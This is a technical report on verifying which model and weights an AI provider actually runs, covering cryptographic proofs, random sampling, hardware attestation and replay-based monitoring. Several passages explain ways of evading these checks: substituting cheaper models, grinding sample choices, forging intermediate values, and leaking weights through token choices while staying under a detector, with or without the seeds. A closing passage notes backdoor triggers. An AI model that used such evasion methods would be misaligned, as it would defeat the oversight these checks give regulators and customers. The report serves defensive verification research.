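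If the prover had claimed a total of 18, it would have had to send a false formula in step 1, such as 8 + 2a. That formula agrees with the true one only at a = 0, so any other random choice of a leaves the prover with another false claim to defend in the next round, and eventually with one that contradicts its commitment. Real systems use arithmetic modulo a prime number and may choose from about 2^255 values, so a false claim has almost no chance of going undetected. The number of rounds grows slowly with the size of the sum, and a sum of a billion numbers takes 30. The last step needs a more elaborate commitment than the plain Merkle tree, because the prover must be able to open it at any values of a and b.

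To prove a whole inference, the prover works backward from the answer, as Liang and colleagues describe. Sumcheck turns a claim about the last layer's output into one claim about that layer's weights and one about its input. That input is the previous layer's output, so the prover repeats this step until the only claims left are about the prompt, which the verifier knows, and committed values, which the prover opens. For operations that are not sums, the prover shows that each result appears in a public table. Of these, softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, takes the longest to prove. It took 56 to 64 percent of the proving time in four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights.

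In the proofs described so far, the verifier has to supply random numbers along the way. In practice, the prover usually derives them by hashing everything it has sent up to that point, a technique called Fiat–Shamir. The prover can then produce the proof without the verifier, and anyone can check it later.

Proofs of this kind need exact arithmetic, but AI chips round their results. Developers therefore replace the model with a version that uses only integers, which loses some accuracy. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes an integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Its most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3 percent of positions in a sample of text. Integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. A provider that wants to prove how its answers were computed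 has to serve the integer version, because otherwise the proofs would be about a model that its customers are not using.

### What full proofs cost

zkLLM, published in 2024, was an early system to prove inference by models with billions of weights. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, reran it on one consumer graphics card with the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. A single proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check. Its developers had reported a proof size of 183 kilobytes.

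Proving takes longer on ordinary processors. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a proof for GPT-2, a model from 2019, took between 104 and 526 seconds for a text of only 16 tokens, depending on the model's size. Quantization affected proving time much less than shortening the text did.

Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. Solberg's Sable proved an inference of 4,096 tokens by the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics card, for 6.4 cents. Per weight and token, that is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM. The proof covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the rule for when to stop. It is large, at about 135 megabytes, and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Each proof also reveals a little about the weights. Solberg calculates that around 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights completely, and recommends the system for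 open-weight models.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which keeps the weights secret. According to the announcement, proofs could expose fraud, such as a routing service secretly substituting a cheaper model, and might also help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. According to Solberg, FlashProve works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 401 billion weights and uses 16 billion for each token. On one H100 chip, it proves about 111 tokens per second in batches of 24 texts of 1,024 tokens each, so a batch takes nearly four minutes. The proof for each request is about 19 megabytes.

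| System | Model tested | What a proof covers | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | One inference | 388 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | A whole reply | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights | By default, one token | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | Yes |

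FlashProve's speed is less impressive given how much its proofs leave unchecked. By default, a proof confirms only one token, the one the model rates most likely to follow the given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard. It does not check the random choices, and if a provider cuts a reply short, the proof will still be valid for the shorter reply. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims for proofs of full replies with a fixed size of 8 megabytes. It reports checking one in 10 milliseconds, but it measured that time on a small reference calculation with 64 rows, which is little evidence of how it would perform on large models.

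*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times the inference itself. Solberg reports 41 to 50 times for Sable. A provider could instead use hardware attestation, which has far less overhead but requires customers to trust the chip and its maker.

### Checking a random sample

A verifier can reduce the cost by demanding proof for only some answers, so long as the provider cannot predict which. If a fraction f of the answers is wrong and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

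1 − (1 − f)^k.

If a provider secretly sends 1 percent of its requests to a cheaper model, the chance that 300 random checks will catch at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. At Sable's price, 300 proofs would cost $19.20. The same 300 checks work about as well for a service with a billion requests as for one with a hundred thousand.

Sampling can detect large-scale cheating but is likely to miss a single targeted falsification. If a provider falsifies one answer in a million, 300 checks have a 0.03 percent chance of finding it. A sample is enough for a regulator checking whether a company is saving money with a weaker model, but a hospital that needs to trust one particular answer needs a proof for that answer.

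The provider must also commit to its answers before anybody knows which ones the verifier will check. If it can generate the random choice privately, it can keep making small changes until the choice misses the false items, which is known as grinding. With a 95 percent chance of detection per attempt, this would take about 20 attempts on average. An outside source of random numbers that the provider cannot influence would prevent it. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which samples the layers of a model instead of whole answers, ran 200 trials of grinding per setting. It applied its method to models as large as the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, though it ran that model only once.

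Anchuri and colleagues take sampling much further in a protocol published in March 2026. The provider runs the model and commits to the value of every unit in every layer. The verifier picks a unit in the last layer at random and checks its value, using the committed weights and the values of the units that feed into it. It then picks one of those units at random and checks it the same way, and so on back to the input. For Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes 12.4 milliseconds. The proof is about 3.4 megabytes, 19 times the size of zkLLM's, and reveals the weights and values along the path.

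In return for this speed, the verifier gives up certainty about most of the calculation. The formal guarantee applies when a provider runs a different model, records that model's intermediate values honestly, and gives answers that differ substantially from the right ones. In the experiments, the intermediate values of Llama 2's base and chat versions differed measurably on every path tested, even though their weights are close. The guarantee would not cover a good quantized copy, because its answers are nearly the same as the original's.

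A cleverer cheat might forge the intermediate values. Anchuri and colleagues tried this by adjusting the inputs step by step until the forged values looked as genuine as possible. None of about 3.5 million paths came close to passing. But they also show that one random path cannot guarantee more than a 1 in N chance of detection, where N is the number of units in the widest layer, because a cheat might need to falsify only one of them. In Llama 2, N is at least 4,096. By the sampling formula, a verifier would need about 12,000 paths for a 95 percent chance of catching such a cheat. At 3.4 megabytes each, the proofs for a single answer would total more than 40 gigabytes.

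Anchuri and colleagues argue that weaker guarantees are enough when a provider faces heavy penalties and answers millions of requests. That seems right for a company that might cut costs by substituting a smaller model. But a state that wanted to hide one important calculation would have the resources to look for a better forgery and a reason to cheat only once.

They also describe an alternative for cases where two servers run the same request and at least one of them is honest. If the results differ, the verifier compares the two servers' records at the halfway point, then halfway through the part that contains the first disagreement, and so on. In a computation of a thousand steps, ten comparisons are enough to find the first disputed step, and the verifier repeats only that step. This takes very little computing, but it requires a second party that holds the weights, which most developers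 of closed models would not accept.

### Proofs about training

A proof of inference doesn't show how the weights were trained, including whether training passed a compute threshold. In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, a way to prove how a model was trained. The trainer saves copies of the weights at intervals and records the data used between them. The verifier repeats the training between some of these copies and checks that each result is close to the next saved copy. Nondeterminism prevents exact matches, so the verifier has to allow small differences. Other researchers later exploited this tolerance to build false records that passed the check.

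In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data, in which the verifier also looks for signs that the trainer left data out of the record or added data to it. Both methods require the trainer to show the verifier its data and intermediate weights, which a company most wants to keep secret.

Zero-knowledge proofs of training avoid this, but they have been very slow. Liang and colleagues collected the reported performance figures. The first practical system, from 2023, took ten minutes to prove the training of a simple statistical model with about 1,000 weights. Kaizen, from 2024, could handle a neural network with 10 million weights, but needed 882 seconds for each training step. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years to prove. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves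 the rest unchanged. It handled models with up to 13 billion weights, with proving times of two to four minutes, but used 2.6 to 3.9 terabytes of memory, equivalent to the memory of at least 32 H100 chips.

zkLLMPoT, which Liang and colleagues published in October 2026, is much faster because it proves something else. It skips the training and proves how well the finished weights perform. First the auditor and the trainer agree on a measure, such as the model's average error in predicting text, and on the range of acceptable results. The trainer commits to its weights. Only then does the auditor choose the texts, so the trainer cannot tune the model to them. The trainer runs the committed weights on these texts and proves the resulting score without revealing the weights.

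Liang and colleagues cite a case in which further training on biomedical papers lowered a model's error on new biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. If a company claimed to have trained such a model, an auditor could ask for an error below 1.1, for example, on articles the auditor chose. The same method can compare a model's scores for two groups of people, or measure how likely it is to refuse dangerous requests.

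Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for 13 billion, with texts of 512 tokens. Checking took less than half a second. Liang and colleagues calculated these times by adding up the times for the main operations, which they measured separately on synthetic integers arranged in the dimensions of real models. They estimated some of the times at other sizes from the measured ones. The totals are a rough guide to how long a complete proof would take, but a working system for real weights and texts could be slower.

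The certificate covers the score of an integer copy of the committed weights on texts the auditor chose, under the agreed measure. It does not show which data the trainer used, how many operations the training took, or whether the model is a distilled copy of a competitor's, so it does not help with the compute thresholds in American, European and Chinese rules. But it could help connect a safety test to a service. If the provider uses the same commitment for its test score and its later proofs of inference, a customer can confirm that the tested weights produced a particular answer, which neither kind of proof can establish alone.

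### What a valid proof leaves open

A company can commit to a poor or dangerous model and then correctly prove that its answers came from that model. The commitment fixes the weights, but somebody still has to find out whether they are useful, safe or properly trained, and they may contain hidden behavior that ordinary tests don't reveal. Gong and colleagues showed in July 2026 that a valid proof also does not guarantee that the provider did as much computing as its model's declared size suggests.

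These proofs also apply only to the calculations that the provider chooses to submit, so they cannot rule out an undeclared model running elsewhere.

### The assumptions behind the proofs

A dishonest prover could still succeed by luck, but designers can make the odds as small as they like. Solberg puts the chance of error in Sable's protocol at 2^−103, or about one in 10^31. Such figures hold only if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

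Sable, FlashProve and the protocol of Anchuri and colleagues build their commitments from hash functions. If someone found a practical way to produce two inputs with the same hash, a prover could commit to one set of weights and open another. zkLLMPoT relies instead on the discrete logarithm problem. In a suitable mathematical group, multiplying an element by itself x times is easy, but working out x from the result is apparently very hard. A prover with a large quantum computer could work out x and forge proofs. The commitments still would not reveal the weights, because the random numbers mixed into them hide the contents even from someone with unlimited computing power. Systems that use Fiat–Shamir also depend on a hash function, whatever kind of commitment they use.

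In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI reported that they had found weaknesses in cryptography. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, but they restricted access to the findings, so outsiders can't easily judge whether hash functions, the discrete logarithm problem or neither is affected. A government should find out before it bases a treaty or a licensing rule on these proofs. A developer can protect the commitments with little effort by publishing two roots, computed with unrelated hash functions, so that a forger would have to break both at once. Replacing a broken proof system would take much longer.

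Software errors are a more ordinary risk. FlashProve's protocol has a security proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The programs that carry out the protocol were only tested, so a mistake in them could still cause a false proof to be accepted.

### A rough estimate for frontier models

FlashProve's results can be scaled up to estimate the proving time and cost for a frontier model. Suppose the model uses 100 billion weights for each token, about six times as many as Llama 4 Maverick. If proving time grows in proportion, one H100 could prove about 18 tokens per second. Proving a request with 10,000 tokens, including the answer, would take a little over nine minutes and cost about 46 cents at $3 per hour for the chip. Proving a million tokens of an agent's work would take more than 15 hours.

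Long texts would probably take more computation than that, because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. Solberg needed 253 seconds to prove four texts of 4,096 tokens, but 398 seconds for one of 16,384, the same total. FlashProve's results are for texts of 1,024 tokens, and agents often work with hundreds of times as many.

Proving every answer is therefore impractical for a large service, which would need 70 to 95 chips generating proofs for each chip answering requests. But proving one answer in a thousand would increase its computing by only 7 to 9.5 percent. A service with a million requests a day would then produce a thousand proofs daily, more than three times as many as the verifier needs for the 95 percent chance calculated above. The main obstacle may be that the provider would have to serve the integer version of the model to everyone.

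Proofs of training are much further from being practical. Suppose that proving a training step cost 50 times as much as running it, which would be far better than the systems of 2023 and 2024 achieved. Proving a whole $200 million run would cost $10 billion. Proving 300 random steps out of 100,000 would cost about $30 million and would probably catch a trainer who departed from the declared procedure in 1 percent of the steps, but would probably miss one who slipped harmful data into only a few steps.

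The trainer would also have to commit to its weights after every step, or it could alter the record once it knew which steps the verifier had chosen. With zkLLMPoT's method, a commitment takes at least 124 seconds per billion weights on one chip, or more than 34 hours for a trillion weights. Hash-based commitments would be faster, but the trainer would still have to hash terabytes of weights 100,000 times.

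## Experiments in checking a server with the provider's cooperation

Attestation and replay cost a provider far less than mathematical proofs but require more trust from the verifier. In attestation, a chip reports what its server has loaded, and the verifier must trust the chip's maker. In replay, the verifier repeats some of the server's work on a machine it trusts. Researchers have tested both methods on real hardware, mostly with models much smaller than frontier models.

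### From a signed report to a signed answer

Suppose a hospital wants to be sure that a provider is using approved weights to answer its questions. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, and the check has five steps.

1. When the server starts, its processor hashes the software it is about to run, from the firmware up to the program that will run the model. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
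2. The processor signs the measurements together with a random number that the verifier has just sent, so the provider can't reuse an old report. The server's AI chips add signed reports of their own. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, each of its chips signs with a private key that the factory fuses into the chip and that no software can read.
3. The verifier checks the signatures and compares the measurements with a list of approved values.
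4. The approved software hashes the weights file and compares the result with the approved hash.
5. For each answer, the software signs a statement that contains the hashes of the weights, the prompt and the answer.

The fourth step is necessary because the server loads the weights as a separate file, after the processor has taken its measurements. In the design of *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), the measured software contains the expected hashes and won't start the model unless the downloaded weights match them. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes software that hashes the weights once at startup and includes that hash in its statement about every later answer. In both designs, the chip's measurements cover only the software. The verifier trusts the hash of the weights because it has examined the software and knows that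 it computes the hash correctly. The provider can therefore keep its weights private, but the verifier needs to inspect the program that loads them.

Without the fifth step, the hospital would learn that some server had loaded the approved weights, but not whether that server had answered its questions. *KNOX* (2026) provides the missing evidence by tying each input and its output to the hash of the weights and to a report from the AI chip.

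Attestation can also help with custody. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes an arrangement in which the weights are encrypted and a separate service releases the decryption key only after the server passes the check. The owner of the data center can run the model but cannot read its weights. If the developer distributes the weights only in this form, the service's records should list every server that could have decrypted them, though they would not list an unencrypted copy left over from training.

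### The Attestable Audits prototype

The same technique can help two parties that distrust each other test a model. A developer doesn't want an auditor to see its weights, and the auditor doesn't want the developer to see the test questions, because the developer could train the model on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which both parties send encrypted files to a trusted execution environment. The environment runs the test and publishes the score with a signed statement containing the hashes of the weights, the test code and the questions. A customer can later receive a statement that links the model's answer to the same weights and score.

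The prototype ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a form of trusted execution environment that uses ordinary processors. The team gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects; a summarization test; and ToxicChat, which includes attempts to provoke toxic replies. They compared the results with those from an unprotected processor and an unprotected AI chip.

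| | Protected processor | Unprotected processor | Unprotected AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries (BERT score) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Protection alone reduced speed by 10 percent, but it required a larger rented machine, which raised the cost to 2.2 times that of the unprotected processor. Schnabl and colleagues report an overhead of 21.7 times compared with an AI chip, but by their prices that figure is for the unprotected processor. The protected run cost 48 times as much as the AI chip. A test of 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the AI chip.

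The team ran the model on a CPU because Nitro Enclaves did not support AI chips. They chose the platform for its basic features, which other platforms share, so that the design would also work on those. They quantized the model because memory was scarce. Eight billion weights take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. An enclave has no disk and keeps its files in memory, so it can need several times as much memory as the files it loads take up.

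The published score is therefore for the 4-bit copy. The design includes a signed statement that the enclave made this copy from the original weights. But the developer might serve the original, and quantization can change accuracy and safety, so somebody would still have to check that the two behave alike. Schnabl and colleagues expected that a version on protected AI chips could run a model of this size without quantization, with an overhead of as little as five times. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a separate design with nearly the same name, runs its benchmarks on protected AI chips.

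### What protection costs on current AI chips

The overhead has turned out to be lower than the expected five times. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran each workload on one server with eight Blackwell-generation B200 chips, first with protection on and then with it off. They kept the disks, models and chips the same.

| Workload | Slowdown from protection |
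|---|---|
| One chip, adapted software | Under 1% |
| One chip, a common serving program as shipped | 34–39% |
| A model with 229 billion weights on four chips | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight chips | About 3% |
| Training on eight chips with 16-bit numbers | 10–13% |

The arithmetic was almost as fast with protection as without it. The delays came from encrypting data entering or leaving a chip. Each instruction from the processor to an AI chip took about 12 microseconds longer. When Asad and Grunseid ran a 9-billion-parameter model on one chip, the server sent about 185 instructions for every step, which added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.51. Software can avoid most of this delay by sending the instructions in bundles and copying results while the chip keeps working.

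Encryption between chips is harder to avoid, and it reduced the speed of the links between them by about 10 to 18 percent. It slows training more than serving because the chips exchange more data during training. It also slows short answers more than long ones because the chips exchange a lot of data while processing the prompt. With a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the slowdown was 14.4 percent for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1 percent for answers of 2,048.

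NVIDIA ran its own test on its newer B300 chips, using a Qwen model with 397 billion weights, and lost between 1.0 and 7.5 percent of throughput. NVIDIA sells these chips and so has a reason to report small losses, but its losses were mostly larger than the smallest ones Asad and Grunseid found, which makes a loss of a few percent more believable. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation takes at startup. They also assumed the chips were secure and measured only how much the security features reduced performance.

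### How many chips one attestation can cover

In 2025, NVIDIA announced a mode that extended this kind of protection to several AI chips at once. It placed eight H100 or H200 chips, and the four switches connecting them, inside one protected machine, but left the traffic between the chips unencrypted to save time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, citing an older report, stated in April 2026 that such protection did not yet work across several chips, but that claim was already out of date.

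Support for Blackwell chips was more limited at first. NVIDIA's release notes describe a version that allowed only one B200 in each protected machine. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user later confirmed that systems with eight B200s worked with a newer driver. Asad and Grunseid then ran models on eight B200s with encrypted links.

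Attestation therefore now works for eight chips in one server. Eight B200 chips have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory in total. A model with one trillion weights fits at eight bits per weight, which takes 1,000 gigabytes, but not at 16 bits, which takes 2,000. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take 1,400 gigabytes at four bits each, leaving very little room for the text the model is working on. One attested server can hold many large models, but the largest need more than one.

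Connecting several protected servers is harder. Asad and Grunseid explain that protection blocks direct transfers between AI chips in different servers, so the data has to pass through the ordinary processors at both ends. They did not measure the delay this causes. NVIDIA (2026) announced that its next system, Vera Rubin NVL72, would begin shipping in fall 2026. The company says it designed the system as one trusted execution environment the size of a rack, but this is a product description rather than a test result.

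In a June 2026 conference talk, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) planned to discuss problems that remain at this scale: inconsistent implementations, gaps in the standards, and the difficulty of binding dozens of components into one trusted system. If that binding is weak, an operator could swap in a different component or pass along a report from another machine. Attesting a frontier training run on tens of thousands of chips is much further off.

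Customers of the main AI services can't yet use attestation, even at the scale where it works. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google and Amazon sell the underlying technology but do not offer it through their main AI model services, and that Anthropic and OpenAI do not document such a feature. It judges that companies could comply with a legal requirement within two to three years by adapting existing systems. Companies also have a security reason to do this work. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* lists protecting model weights as one of two main reasons to adopt confidential inference.

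### What the verifier still has to trust

These systems were built for a developer that rents servers and does not trust the data center's owner. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* covers attacks by administrators of the servers, storage and network. It excludes malicious software supplied by the model's provider, flaws in the program that runs the model, a corrupt administrator of the key service, physical attacks, and indirect leaks through side channels such as timing or power use.

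When a regulator does the checking, the provider is the party under suspicion, and it writes the software and may own the building that houses the servers. The regulator can inspect the software and approve only the hash of the version it inspected. Physical access is harder to guard against, and attackers who had it have defeated protections of this kind. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls for research on tamper protection that could withstand well-funded attackers, possibly including states. Until such protection exists, an attestation is much better evidence about a company that rents servers from a neutral party than about a government that runs its own.

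A verifier could also ask the provider to repeat a test on hardware from several makers, so that a single dishonest or careless maker could not falsify the result. Schnabl and colleagues suggest this but note that each platform receives the weights and the test questions, so one compromised platform is enough to leak them.

### Why honest runs differ

Replay needs no special chips, but it has to handle nondeterminism, which comes from rounding. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, the result, 100.4, rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but they add up thousands of numbers at a time.

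Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, identify the server's load as the most common source of these differences. A server processes many requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds numbers. In a model that uses only some of its weights for each token, a tiny difference can also cause the model to use different weights, which may change the result more.

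Most of these rounding differences do not change the answer. To pick a token, many servers give each candidate a score, add a random number to it and choose the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value from which any computer can generate the same sequence. Suppose "car" has a total of 2.31 and "vehicle" has 2.30. A rounding difference of 0.02 could reverse their order, so an honest server might return either word. If the totals were 5.3 and 2.3, rounding would be very unlikely to explain why a server returned the word with the lower total. In the experiments of Rinberg and colleagues, the prompt and the seed practically determined about 98 percent of tokens.

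### How a verifier replays an answer

The server's operator records every prompt, answer and seed, and the verifier selects some of them at random. The verifier feeds each selected prompt and answer through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass. It doesn't generate the answer again, because one different token would change all the text after it. The pass gives the model's scores at every position, and the verifier adds the random numbers from the seed to these scores to find which token an honest server should have chosen.

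A single pass also saves money. According to Rinberg and colleagues, chips process existing text at least three to five times as efficiently as they generate new text. Checking 1 percent of answers this way would therefore add well under 1 percent to a service's computing.

When a recorded token differs from the expected one, the verifier measures the gap Δ between their totals. Rinberg and colleagues convert the gap into a score,

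log Φ(−Δ / (σ√2)),

where σ is the assumed size of the rounding noise and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number falls below z. A token that matches has a gap of zero and scores −0.69. With σ = 1, a gap of about 3.5 gives a score of −5, which is the recommended threshold. A token that scores lower counts as "suspicious" if it is near the top of the model's own ranking and "dangerous" if it is not.

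If the provider did not choose the seed, the verifier can check that the model would have picked the tokens in the text, as well as the intermediate values of the calculation. Some earlier methods compared only the intermediate values. With those methods, as Rinberg and colleagues point out, a dishonest provider could write any text it liked, run it through the model afterwards and submit the resulting values.

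Rinberg and colleagues developed this detector to stop a compromised server from leaking weights in its answers. They aimed it mainly at the step from SL3 to SL4 on RAND's scale. Any hidden message has to change some tokens, so the number of tokens the detector would accept limits how much a server can leak, whatever method it uses.

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, on 500 prompts each. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the detector limited undetected leaks to less than 0.5 percent of the information in the answers, with a false-positive rate below 1 percent. At that rate, a leak that would have taken one day would take more than 200 days. The 0.5 percent figure is an upper limit, and they expect real leaks to be much slower.

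The same scores can reveal when a provider secretly serves a cheaper version of its model. Rinberg and colleagues cite a parallel study in which Adam Karvonen's team could distinguish a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

These results assume that nobody can alter the log, predict which answers the verifier will check, or tamper with the trusted machine. Those assumptions are plausible when a developer's security team checks the developer's own servers. They are harder to justify when a regulator suspects the developer, because the developer keeps the log and owns the weights. The regulator would need a log that the developer cannot edit and a machine that both sides trust to hold the weights.

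### Adding up weak evidence

A server that deviates only slightly may never produce a token that looks dangerous by itself, so the verifier has to combine evidence from many responses. Repeating an ordinary statistical test causes too many false alarms. If each test has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, 100 independent tests have a 63 percent chance of at least one. A sequential test avoids this by keeping a running score that the verifier can check after every response.

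Suppose that 1 percent of an honest server's responses contain a mismatch too large to ignore, and that the verifier wants to catch a server with a rate of 2 percent. The score starts at 1. A response with such a mismatch is twice as likely at the 2 percent rate, so each one multiplies the score by 0.02/0.01 = 2. Each response without one multiplies the score by 0.98/0.99, which lowers it by about 1 percent. The verifier flags the server when the score reaches 100.

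After 1,000 responses, an honest server will typically have produced 10 mismatches and the suspect server 20:

honest server: 2^10 × (0.98/0.99)^990 ≈ 0.04

suspect server: 2^20 × (0.98/0.99)^980 ≈ 50

If the server is honest, the average of the next multiplier is

0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 0.02 + 0.98 = 1,

so the score has no tendency to rise on average. A result called Ville's inequality then says that the chance of its ever reaching 100 is at most 1 in 100, however long the verifier keeps checking.

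For the suspect server, the logarithm of the score grows by an average of

0.02 × ln 2 + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.99) ≈ 0.0039

per response. The alarm requires a rise of ln 100, or about 4.6, so the verifier catches the server after roughly 1,200 responses on average. A service that replays 1,000 responses a day would need just over a day.

By the same calculation, the verifier will probably never catch a server whose mismatch rate is below about 1.44 percent, because the logarithm of the server's score tends to fall. If the verifier has misjudged the honest rate and it is really 1.5 percent, an honest server's score will slowly rise and cause a false alarm after about 12,000 responses on average.

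### Detection and false alarms on four models

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) applied a more flexible version of this test. It does not require a suspect server's mismatch rate in advance, because it adjusts the size of each multiplier based on earlier responses.

The test also has to distinguish small gaps from large ones. Between 41 and 87 percent of honest responses contained at least one mismatched token, so a mismatch alone is weak evidence of dishonesty. But honest mismatches are rare when the gap is large. Among honest tokens, 10 to 40 percent mismatched in the lowest of seven ranges of gap size, compared with less than 0.1 percent in the highest. The test therefore keeps seven scores, each with a different minimum gap, and raises an alarm when their average reaches 200.

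For each model, the team used 125 honest responses to set the gaps and another 125 to estimate how often honest mismatches exceed them. Because this second sample is small, they used a cautious upper estimate of each rate. With these estimates, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 percent.

They then simulated two kinds of compromised server, one that did not know the seeds and one that did. Knowing the seeds let the second server keep its deviations closer to an honest server's noise, and they tested it at three rates of leakage. The table gives the share of 1,000 simulated streams in which the alarm went off within 250 responses.

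| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Server without the seeds | Server with the seeds (lowest, middle and highest rate) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 100% | 0%, 45.9%, 100% | 0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 100% | 0%, 0%, 1.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 100% | 5.6%, 100%, 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 100% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0% |

Against the server without the seeds, the alarm typically went off after 6 to 14 responses. The team also tried a simpler rule that raised an alarm at the first token in Rinberg and colleagues' "dangerous" category. This rule missed every leak from that server and raised a false alarm on every honest stream. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine evidence from several tokens, and this result shows that the choice greatly affects accuracy.

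An intruder who has access to the seeds is much harder to detect, so a provider that uses replay should generate the random numbers in a separate component that an intruder on the main server cannot read. The two models with the lowest detection rates, OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, use only some of their weights for each token, as many large models do. They also had the most mismatches when the server was honest, which makes a dishonest server harder to detect. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that four models are too few to attribute the low detection rates to the architecture.

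The absence of false alarms is limited evidence because all 1,000 honest streams for each model came from resampling the same 250 responses. The servers also handled one request at a time, so the experiment did not include changing load, the main source of rounding differences on a commercial server. A busy service might produce more honest mismatches, and the check might then miss more leaks.

The 1 percent guarantee applies only if the server was uncompromised during calibration and if the later prompts, software and hardware resemble those used then. After a software update, a provider would have to recalibrate when it was sure that nobody had compromised the server. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues add that the leaks their test missed may be too slow to carry a large weights file but could still carry a small secret, such as a password.

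### Choosing between attestation and replay

| | Attestation | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier must trust | The chip makers, the approved software, and the physical security of the server | The machine that repeats the work, the log, the seeds, and the secrecy of the sample |
| Cost | Usually 1 to 8 percent of serving speed with well-configured software | Well under 1 percent of computing if the verifier checks 1 percent of answers |
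| Identity | Strong: the software compares exact hashes | Moderate: different weights give different answers, but a tiny change may go unnoticed |
| Deployment | Strong for every signed answer | Strong for large-scale substitution, weak for a single false answer |
| Custody | Shows which servers received the key to the weights | Limits leaks through answers, but not through other routes |

Attestation is the better choice for a hospital that needs to trust each answer, if it trusts the chip maker and whoever guards the server. Replay suits a developer worried about intruders, because it already has a trusted copy of the weights and can start without replacing its chips.

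Using attestation and replay together would make cheating considerably harder. A provider that broke into its own chips could forge an attestation for a cheaper model, but that model's answers would not match the replay. A server that leaked data too slowly for replay to detect would need altered software, which attestation is designed to reveal. Running the replay inside a trusted execution environment would also let a regulator check a closed-weight model without holding its weights. The replay should then run on chips from a different maker than the provider's, since otherwise a single flaw could defeat both checks.

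## What examining the weights can reveal about a model's behavior

Attestation and replay can show that a server runs the approved weights, but somebody still has to decide whether those weights deserve approval. A verifier can't decide that by reading the file. Source code has named variables and separate steps that people can follow, so an inspector can point to a line that approves every loan from one address. A weights file is a list of unlabeled numbers. Training sets them all together, one behavior may depend on millions of them, and each may contribute to many behaviors. Verifiers therefore learn about the weights mostly by experimenting on them.

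### What a verifier can do with the weights

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor look inside the model and change it. The difference matters most for rare behavior. A backdoor, for example, is a deliberately planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. If the trigger is three tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10^15 possible triggers. An auditor testing a million per second would need about 32 years to try them all.

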